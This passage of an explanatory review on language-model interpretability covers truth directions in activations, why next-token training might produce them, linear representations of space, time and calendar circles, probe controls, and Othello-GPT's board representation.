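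There is also good evidence for truth directions that are not general. Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, and a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Ying's team removed everything that a linear probe could use for one kind of truth. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but now transferred to only some of the other kinds. So some directions seem to work for several kinds of truth but not all. This is the "spectrum" in the title of their paper, and it is consistent with both the successes and the failures of transfer.

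To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small. The helpful directions mainly made wrong answers less probable where the model already favoured the right one, and did little to correct its mistakes.

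Marks and Tegmark's steering had a far larger effect, but on a different behaviour, since their model only had to label a given statement as true or false. Ying's team also used a different method to find their directions, logistic regression, and a direction that classifies well can steer badly. Their general direction had to fit sycophancy as well as facts, and the direction specific to sycophancy harmed the answers even more than the general one. Their experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that models use a single truth direction to recall facts, but a model could still use one to judge a statement it has read.

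## Why would predicting text produce a truth direction?

In its initial training, a language model learns only to predict the next token. It receives no labels for truth, and its training text contains plenty of errors, jokes and lies. If a truth direction forms anyway, tracking truth must improve the predictions. How it improves them affects what the direction can represent.

Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who claims that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore raise the probability of "flat" and predict the text better.

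Their evidence from real text comes from *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a collection of English Wikipedia articles in which annotators labelled every mention of an event by whether it happened. Among 71,274 mentions with a certain label, 2.1% were "certain-false", meaning the event certainly did not happen. Both mentions were certain-false in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. So when one mention is certain-false, the chance that another in the same article is also certain-false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

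This is a small effect, and it may not concern false statements. In *MAVEN-Fact*, the label means that an event definitely did not occur. "The minister did not resign" mentions an event that did not occur, but the sentence may be true. An article about cancelled plans will contain several such mentions without any errors. The figures are therefore indirect evidence at best. The study did not measure clustering on conspiracy-theory websites, where it may be much stronger.

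### How much a model gains by tracking truth

To test whether co-occurrence is enough, Ravfogel and colleagues created artificial data in which it is the only clue. Each training example has the form x y x′ y′, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, both are chosen at random from A possible attributes. True and false examples use the same words, so a model can't use vocabulary or style to tell them apart.

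Consider the prediction of y′ by a model that has memorised every fact but ignores whether the first pair was correct. When A is large, its best option is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss, measured in bits, is then

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂((1 − ρ)/A) = H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ A

where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether the example is true.

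A model that checks the first pair removes this uncertainty, because a random attribute is rarely correct. In a true example it can predict y′ with certainty, so its loss is zero. In a false example all A attributes are equally likely, so its loss is log₂ A. The average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ A, so checking the first pair saves H₂(ρ). At ρ = 0.8 this is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. The saving peaks at 1 bit when half the examples are true and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive is much weaker in real text, where one false statement is far from a guarantee that the next is also false.

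### Expected and observed attributes

A transformer with a single layer can learn to make this check. In the simplest version that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, attention takes a plain average over the tokens so far, after multiplying each by a learned matrix W. Every token has an input vector e and an output vector u, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. After training, W roughly does the following, if we set all its coefficients to 1:

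W e(x) = u(g(x)) − e(x)

W e(y) = e(g⁻¹(y)) − u(y)

For a subject, W produces the attribute that should follow and subtracts the subject itself. For an attribute, it produces the subject that should have come before and subtracts the attribute. After "France Paris", the sum of the two is

u(Paris) − e(France) + e(France) − u(Paris) = 0

The expected and observed tokens match, so everything cancels. After "France Tokyo", the sum is

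u(Paris) − e(France) + e(Japan) − u(Tokyo)

The four vectors for a false pair are perpendicular and have length 1, so their sum has a squared length of 4. The vectors for a true pair cancel to zero.

A linear probe cannot use this difference before the activation is rescaled, for the same reason that it cannot combine association and negation by itself. At that point, the activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. The two true pairs, "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo", together contain the same parts as the two false pairs, "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris", so any linear probe gives both sets the same total score.

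Normalisation, a standard step in transformers, solves the problem by rescaling each activation to a fixed length. The activation at y's position is e(y), plus a vector p that marks the position, plus half of the sum above (half because attention averages over two tokens). This assumes that W's terms for the positions cancel. The squared length is 1 + 1 = 2 for a true pair and 2 + ¼ × 4 = 3 for a false one. After division by the length, the component along p is 1/√2, or 0.71, for true pairs and 1/√3, or 0.58, for false ones. A probe along p with a cut-off of 0.64 therefore separates true pairs from false ones for every subject.

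The rescaling also improves the prediction of y′. After a true pair, the activation comes mostly from the second subject, so rescaling gives the correct attribute a relatively high score. After the false pair in "France Rome Japan", the leftover vector gives Paris as high a score as Tokyo, so the model's prediction is less confident.

### Memorisation comes first

Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer model, including its token vectors and attention, on data with 512 subjects in which 99% of examples were true. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first pair. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. This order makes sense because a model cannot compare an observed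 attribute with an expected one until it has learned what to expect.

The direction took longer to appear when false examples were rarer. It still formed when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. Without false examples, attention apparently learns to ignore the first pair because it is no longer useful. If so, a model trained on perfectly accurate text might have no truth direction.

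The same two phases occurred in small transformers trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. But the researchers had paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false, so the experiment does not test whether ordinary text has this structure. They also used one relation at a time, such as where people work, which leaves open whether a single direction would apply to several relations.

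Models trained on ordinary text are a harder test of the hypothesis. Llama 3 8B gave the correct language for a person about 4.5 times as much probability after two true statements of the same kind as after two false ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to raise that probability, even after false statements. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the false statements might only have led the model to treat names and languages as randomly paired.

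The team tested whether a linear probe could tell true contexts from false ones in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions saved during training. The AUROC was 0.38 before training, which is no better than chance, 0.59 after 3,000 steps and 0.83 at the end. Marks and Tegmark's study lacked this comparison with an untrained network. Over the same period, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 0% to 24% and then 88%, so memorisation and truth encoding overlapped rather than occurring in two distinct phases.

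Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia, where the separation between true and false statements builds up gradually over many layers. The incentive may be the same in large models, but the mechanism is probably different. They present their mechanism as one possible way for a truth direction to form.

### Sources that tend to be right

An earlier explanation, from Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, is based on who wrote the text. They suggest that reliable sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group these sources into a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether the current text belongs to it, and continue the text accordingly. The model can use style as a cue in this explanation, which it cannot do with the artificial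 data of Ravfogel and colleagues.

Joshi and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict from a TruthfulQA question alone whether Alpaca would answer it truthfully, though the probe's F1 score was only about 0.65. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its share of truthful answers to the others from 39% to 74%, even though the two sets of questions had no facts in common. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered that share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it.

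Part of this gain may come from the model learning to say "no", which is often correct on TruthfulQA because many of its questions rest on a false premise. On a separate set of misconceptions, the researchers rated 54% of the model's answers truthful before fine-tuning on truthful answers and 59% afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error.

They also trained small transformers on equations from several artificial agents. Each operator had two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, one of which was picked at random to count as true. In one version of the data, some agents were mostly right about every operator and others mostly wrong. A probe could then predict whether the model's answer would be true, even for operators the probe hadn't been trained on. In another version, each agent was right about different operators, and the probe's results were lower and less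 consistent.

Because the true interpretation was chosen at random, only the grouping of the agents mattered. If the researchers had swapped the labels "true" and "false", learning the same grouping would have been just as useful to the network. In a related experiment, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever agent the equation came from. The persona account can therefore explain how a network learns which sources agree, but we need a further reason to think that the sources that agree are right.

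### Why concepts become linear

Neither hypothesis says much about why large networks would encode truth, or anything else, as a direction. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive this from how a model computes probabilities. A model turns a context d into a vector f(d), and the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(f(d) · g(y)), where g(y) is now the token's output vector. It follows that

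ln [P(king | d) / P(queen | d)] = f(d) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose the odds of male to female are the same for rulers as for other people in every context d that leaves the person's sex open. Then f(d) · (g(king) − g(queen)) equals f(d) · (g(man) − g(woman)) in all these contexts. The two difference vectors can therefore diverge only in directions that don't affect the predictions in those contexts, so one direction distinguishes male from female in both pairs.

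Real odds rarely match so exactly, but training can have a similar effect. If the context makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero, which a model can approach but never reach. Training therefore keeps lengthening the difference vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, these vectors all converge to the same direction.

This argument depends on next-token statistics, not the architecture, and it applies to concepts whether or not they are part of a world model. The linearity of a truth direction is therefore weak evidence that the network represents anything beyond text statistics. The theory also fits truth less well than sex, because it assumes that the next token determines the value of each concept. "Queen" is always female, but "Tokyo" can complete a true statement or a false one.

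### True, or usual in the training text

In the data of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" attribute is by definition the one that most often follows the subject. If a corpus paired Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the same mechanism would predict Sydney and classify Canberra as the error. The resulting direction would be abstract, because it would work for every subject and not depend on particular words, but it would measure agreement with the training text.

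Marks and Tegmark's simple, uncontroversial statements cannot be used to distinguish this from truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that showing what a probe measures requires test cases for which the candidate properties give different answers. One could train a network on text that often claims one town lies north of another, but mentions distances, borders and journeys that place the first town to the south. A truth direction learned from other subjects would then classify as true either the frequent claim or the one supported by the rest of the evidence.

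The closest experiment so far changed the training text but not the facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as established, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then applied a truth probe trained on general knowledge. For most claims, the probe rated the false version as true and the original fact as false, in agreement with the fine-tuning documents.

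The probe still classified the most blatant falsehoods as false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The direction may depend on consistency with other knowledge, or on frequency, since the correct law must be far more common in the original training text. Frequency cannot be the only influence, though, because a persuasive prompt also reversed many of the probe's classifications without any fine-tuning.

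In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to tell false claims from true ones. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The network may have kept some record that the detectable claims were false. But the generated documents also used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have relied on traces of this wording.

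In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide evidence that fine-tuning a network on a false claim can make it represent that claim as true without damaging its general ability to distinguish true claims from false ones. They used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the activations of Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning on one false claim, these words no longer appeared for that claim but still appeared for other false claims.

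Even without earlier knowledge, a model's preference for correct answers can depend on more than their frequency. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give correct solutions 50% of the probability. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave them 59%. When the errors of each type all followed one false rule, it gave them 49%. However, smaller models showed no preference for correct answers over random errors, and the 86-million-weight model favoured correct answers over one other false rule. Krestnikov measured only the models' outputs, not a truth direction. Still, the result suggests that training can favour correct answers because they follow a rule, an advantage that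 a consistent system of falsehoods may share.

A person who read only forged documents would also form false beliefs, so a network that follows its training text may still have a model of the world. None of these experiments tested a frequent falsehood against surrounding evidence that contradicts it, so it is still unknown which of the two a truth direction would match.

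## Does the arrangement of representations mirror relations in the world?

Truth directions and features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge each concern a single property. The test of structural correspondence requires relations among representations to match relations in the world. Researchers have looked for such matches in geography, the calendar and simple counting.

### A map from place names

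In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from the Llama 2 models. They ran almost 40,000 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these recordings, and tested it on other names. They also trained probes for places in the United States and in New York City, and for three kinds of date: when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when the *New York Times* published headlines.

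Such probes are usually scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. In the 70B model, the linear probe scored 0.911 for places worldwide. A non-linear probe reached only 0.926, so the linear one recovers nearly all the readable information. Predictions became more accurate through the first half of the layers and then stopped improving. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions noticeably worse.

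A probe can still get a high R² when the model has no map. Suppose the model represents a place's location only with a feature for its country, and the country features are at right angles to each other. A probe can then give the France feature a weight of 46, the average latitude of France, and the Kenya feature a weight of about 0. It would put Lille and Marseille at the same latitude, but its R² would still be high because most countries are small compared with the globe. The probe would have learned the geography from its labels, because the model would represent only which country each place is in.

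Gurnee and Tegmark tested this explanation by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. If the model had only separate country features, a probe trained without French places would have no weight for the France feature, so its predictions for French places would carry no information about where France is. The error in the table is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a given place's true position than that place's own predicted position is. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the other datasets, the researchers left out one state, borough, century, decade or year at a time.

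| Llama 2 70B | R² | Error, normal training | Error, region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probe usually placed a country left out of its training data in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents the coordinates, since features for larger regions, such as continents, could have the same effect. The results for dates look better, but the test is easier, because a probe trained on the 1960s and the 1980s can interpolate the 1970s.

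The map might also come from word statistics, since texts often mention neighbouring towns together. Earlier researchers recovered rough coordinates from such statistics, but only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. Gurnee and Tegmark's map of 40,000 places is much more detailed, but they did not apply the older methods to the same names, so we don't know how much their map improves on one built from word counts.

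### Does the model use the map?

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a probe can find a map that the model does not use. They therefore looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. One such neuron in the 7B model tracks release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [artist] was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book.

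Gurnee and Tegmark also set individual "space neurons" to zero and looked at which predictions worsened most. For one neuron, many were predictions of the word "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna being among the tallest active volcanoes there. For another, most were codes for tropical climates. Climate depends on latitude, so the model may use location for more than naming places. But they list only the ten worst-affected predictions for each neuron, and no experiment tested a spatial inference, such as which of two cities is farther north. They claim only that the models have the "basic ingredients" of a world model.

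### Circles for days and months

Latitude and longitude can each have their own direction. The days of the week are harder to separate this way because they repeat. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions at once.

A two-dimensional representation may just combine two simpler features. Engels and colleagues call it reducible if, after some rotation, its coordinates are statistically independent, or if it splits into features that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent coordinates, and dog breeds might be features that exclude one another. A circle fits neither case, because a point on a circle of radius 1 with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0, so the coordinates are not independent, and at most points both are nonzero.

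To find such features, the researchers grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Two others did the same for the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. The autoencoder was trained without calendar labels. Among 1,000 groups, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a measure of irreducibility. The researchers could not explain why they had found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features.

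They then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly and 29 of 49 about days. Mistral 7B got 125 and 31 right. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so an orderly arrangement doesn't guarantee that a model can reason with it.

To test whether the two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activation for day number α to the point

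(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

The researchers moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question about the other day. The circle's two coordinates were therefore nearly enough to determine which day the model treated the question as being about. Mistral's representation of "very early on Monday" also fell on the side of Monday nearer to Sunday, and its representation of "very late on Monday" fell on the side nearer to Tuesday.

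### Calendar questions in base ten

If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, it could add two days by rotating 2/7 of a turn. Small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic use circles to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B has such circles but uses a different method. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

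The sum appears in layer 18, at the last token of the question. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying produced the expected month about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Copying from a question about August into an ordinary sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the questions about months, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

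The most telling result comes from questions with the same answer. March can be month 3 or, after going round the year once, month 15. Both are the same point on a circle of twelve months, but copying the activations for each into an ordinary addition problem produced different numbers. The model evidently still represented the full sum at this stage. A calendar circle for the answer appeared reliably at that position only in layers 22 to 25.

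About 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18, 28 in all, do most of this addition. Setting them all to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Groups of these neurons respond to the sum with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the model does calculate with circles, but their periods match decimal numbers rather than the calendar.

The two studies are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word for the day or month, where the circle supplies the starting point for the later addition. Their stronger claim, that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation for these tasks, doesn't fit the addition step in Llama 3.1 8B, though they tested Llama 3 and Mistral, and other models may work differently. A representation can thus mirror the calendar while the model solves calendar problems with general arithmetic.

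### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the model does calculate with the shape itself. Some documents break every line at a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To predict the next line break from tokens alone, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters the line already has, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

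The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and 95% of their variance lies in six dimensions. The count therefore doesn't lie along one direction, even though a linear probe can predict it from an early layer with an R² of 0.985.

A spiral shows how both findings can be true. Put the count n at the point

(n/150, cos(2πn/50), sin(2πn/50))

Multiplying the first coordinate by 150 gives n exactly, just as the height of a step on a spiral staircase identifies the step, but the points do not lie on a line. Garg and colleagues call a feature linearly accessible if a linear probe can read it, and linearly represented if it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation. The count on the spiral is linearly accessible but not linearly represented.

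The curve also makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by their dot product. If the count i and the line width k were numbers along a single direction, their dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing with i and has no special value near the end of a line. If they are instead points on a circle at angles iθ and kθ, and the model rotates the count by three steps, the dot product is cos((i + 3 − k)θ), which is largest when exactly three characters remain.

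Haiku does something similar with its more complicated curves. One attention head rotates the count to line up with slightly larger line widths, which raises the similarity between matching vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1. A random head in the same layer shows hardly any such pattern. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left on the line.

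Removing the count's subspace greatly worsened Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with that for another changed whether Haiku broke the line. This is strong evidence of structural correspondence, because the model uses a relation between positions on the curve to work out a relation between lengths. The lengths are a property of the text, not of the world beyond it, but Haiku could hardly get them from which words tend to occur together.

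### What curves mean for autoencoders

The weekday circle and the counting curve are both exceptions to the strong linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature is a single direction. Both fit a looser version in which a feature may occupy a few dimensions, and Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in that sense. Lee and colleagues list other exceptions to the strong version, including spirals for numbers in several models and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

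Such curves also affect how to interpret a dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that together cover character counts from 1 to 150. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the position between them. The ten features reconstruct the curve well, but someone who examined them one by one might conclude that Haiku sorts positions into ten categories, when it represents position as a single, nearly continuous quantity.

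The sparsity penalty is lower when an autoencoder represents a circle with many directions spread around it, only a few of which are active at a time. Two directions would be enough to describe the circle, but both would be active almost everywhere, and ReLU does not allow the negative strengths that each would need on half of the circle. Bricken's team had worried that an autoencoder could keep splitting a curve into more pieces. In Haiku, the counting features recurred in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split further by line width.

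Grouping related autoencoder latents can recover the original shape. Engels and colleagues found a plane this way, and on layer 8 of Mistral, intervening in it worked almost as well as intervening in a circle fitted to labelled days. On layer 6, intervening in the plane still worked, but the circle fitted on layer 8 had no useful effect. So even when single latents are misleading, a group of them may pick out something the network uses.

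### Categories inside categories

Concepts also form hierarchies, as "mammal" falls under "animal". According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues proposed that the vector for a narrow category is the vector for the broader one plus a vector perpendicular to it. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal". Park and colleagues found that the angle between the broader category's vector and this difference was close to 90 degrees in a language model.

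The comparison with a random vector in place of "animal" is less informative than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector r is nearly perpendicular to the vector m for "mammal". If both have length 1, then

(m − r) · r = m · r − r · r ≈ 0 − 1 = −1

The random vector therefore fails the test regardless of what the model has learned. Golechha and colleagues showed that whitening, which rescales a space so that it varies equally in all directions, can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. A more demanding control would shuffle the words among the categories and repeat the whole analysis. The theory behind these results applies only to the last layer, where the geometry is closely tied to the choice of the next word. Park and colleagues did not find a direction for the part-whole relation in Llama 2 7B.

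### Control tasks

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for probes that identify parts of speech, are based on shuffled labels. A control task assigns each word an arbitrary category that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be in category 7. These categories are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does well on both, its success on the real task may also come from memorisation.

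A control for the world map could move whole countries to random positions while keeping the places within each country together. If a probe learned this scrambled map as well as the real one, it would probably be relying on which country each place is in. Assigning each place random coordinates would be too easy a control, because no probe could predict them for new names.

The weekday circle needs a control of this kind. Seven points span at most six dimensions once we subtract their average, and Engels and colleagues fitted their circle within the five directions of greatest variance. If the seven days were arranged at random, five of the six dimensions would still reproduce, on average, five sixths of a perfect circle's variance. A good fit for the days is therefore weak evidence that they are arranged in a circle. For twelve months, the average would be only five elevenths.

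In many layers, the circle appears in the two directions of greatest variance, which the researchers found without using labels, so it does not depend on the fit. Seven points in random order around a loop would match the calendar, in either direction, one time in 360. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million.

### Why a random network can pass

Control tasks test how much a probe can learn by itself, but the network can also make a probe's success misleading. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough network with random weights.

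Each unit of such a network computes a random function ψ(x) of the input x, for example a cosine wave with a random direction and frequency. Many properties z can be written as an average of all such functions, each multiplied by a suitable weight β. With only d random functions, a probe can use the same weights:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ βᵢ ψᵢ(x)

Like an opinion poll, this estimate becomes more accurate as the sample grows. If no function exceeds K in size and the weights have a mean square of at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. A wide enough network therefore makes the error as small as one likes, without learning anything about z.

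The argument is limited by R, which becomes very large if z changes abruptly with the input. The position of a fish in a picture changes smoothly with the pixels, but the position of a place does not change smoothly with its name, since Bali and Mali are far apart and their names differ by one letter. An untrained language model would therefore probably do badly on Gurnee and Tegmark's unseen names, although they did not test one. The argument applies mainly to properties that are already present in the input.

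### Predicting the activations from the world

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter standard, which they call a linear world model. Let z̃ be the properties of interest, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The network has a linear world model of them if its activations have the form

f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where W and μ are fixed and ε is uncorrelated with z̃. The variance of ε must be at most σ² times the variance that z̃ contributes. When σ² is small, the activations reflect these properties and hardly anything else. This is much more demanding than Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, which requires only that a simple function can read the properties from the activations.

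An ordinary probe predicts z from f. To test the stricter standard, Kutluozen and colleagues also predict f from z, and call the result reverse predictivity:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f‖²

Here E is an average over inputs, and W_rev and μ are the values that give the smallest error. The formula measures the fraction of the variance in the activations that is a linear function of z. Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, where two are the properties we want and the rest are unrelated. An ordinary probe has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 2/100.

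They tested the measure in a simulation with two properties, the coordinates of a point in a square. A fixed random transformation turned each point into 256 numbers, which were fed into a small neural network. Some networks had random weights, while others were trained to output the coordinates, with either no weight decay or strong weight decay, which penalises large weights. The table gives the results for networks with 1,024 features and for DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images.

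| | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Simulation, trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Simulation, random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| DINOv3, random weights | 0.33 | 0.02 |

In the simulation, reverse predictivity distinguishes a trained network from a random one, but the ordinary probe does not. Training with weight decay flattened the activations into a plane with the layout of the original square. In the random network, the activations formed a curved surface from which a probe could still read both coordinates. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because reading a property from a direction with little variance requires large weights, which weight decay penalizes. If a property changes the activation by only 0.1, the read-out needs a weight of 10 to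 recover a change of 1.

For DINOv3, the properties were the positions of people and animals in 20,000 computer-generated scenes, drawn in two styles. With 768 features, the random network did not match the trained one even on the ordinary probe, though the random network's score rose to 0.66 when the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights. In one style, the trained model reached 35% of the highest reverse R² its activations allowed, compared with 5% for the random one. When probes trained on one style were tested on the other, the average correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.65 for the trained model and 0.23 for the random one. Training therefore added structure, but the model was far from a linear world model of these scenes.

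Results for other images were mixed. On photographs of faces, two trained models reached 28–36% of their maximum, while random ones reached 7–11%. But on two standard sets of artificial images, training raised the ordinary R² and lowered the reverse R². The random networks' activations for these images varied in very few directions, which makes a high reverse R² easier to get. Larger versions of DINOv3 also had a higher ordinary R² for the positions in the scenes but a lower reverse R². A low reverse R² therefore doesn't necessarily mean a model is worse, since a larger model may represent more besides the properties being tested.

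Kutluozen and colleagues stress that a low score on their tests rules out a linear world model for the chosen properties, but a high score doesn't establish one. A low score also doesn't rule out other kinds of world model, because a faithful representation that lies on a curve scores badly too. For example, the spiral for character counts has a reverse R² of only about 0.11, even though the count determines every point on it.

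They propose applying the tests to language models, including probes for space and time. Gurnee and Tegmark's map would probably fall well short of a linear world model, because the directions of greatest variance in the model's activations separated kinds of place, such as cities and natural landmarks. This would show that location is only one of many things the model encodes about a place. The case for the map would still depend on the missing countries and on whether the model uses location when it answers.

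## Do networks keep a consistent model of a situation?

Unlike a map of cities, a network's model of a game or journey has to be updated as the situation changes. To test whether a network does this, researchers need to know the true state at every step. Othello, chess and street plans make this possible because a short program can work out the state from the moves.

### A board from lists of moves

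In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the current board, which depends on the order of all earlier moves.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or the information that A4 is next to A5. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. The researchers also trained a network without the games that open on C5, a quarter of all possible games.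 Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised sequences cannot explain the result.

Li's team then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network. This gap suggests that the probe wasn't working out the board itself from a record of the moves, as Andreas warns a probe might. The untrained network's activations also contain information about the moves, so a probe that could do this should have done better on that network.

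To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, the researchers adjusted the activations from a middle layer onwards until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If N moves were legal, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well (2.59 to 0.06) for boards that no legal game can reach, which cannot have occurred in the training data.

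### One square under two labellings

Li's team concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear one by changing the probe's labels. They trained the probe to classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) rather than as black or white. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

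Suppose a black disc on D3 goes uncaptured for several turns. The disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is, so its label changes every turn. Let m be the activation's score along the direction for this square, with 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

| Player to move | Disc on D3 | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
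| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |

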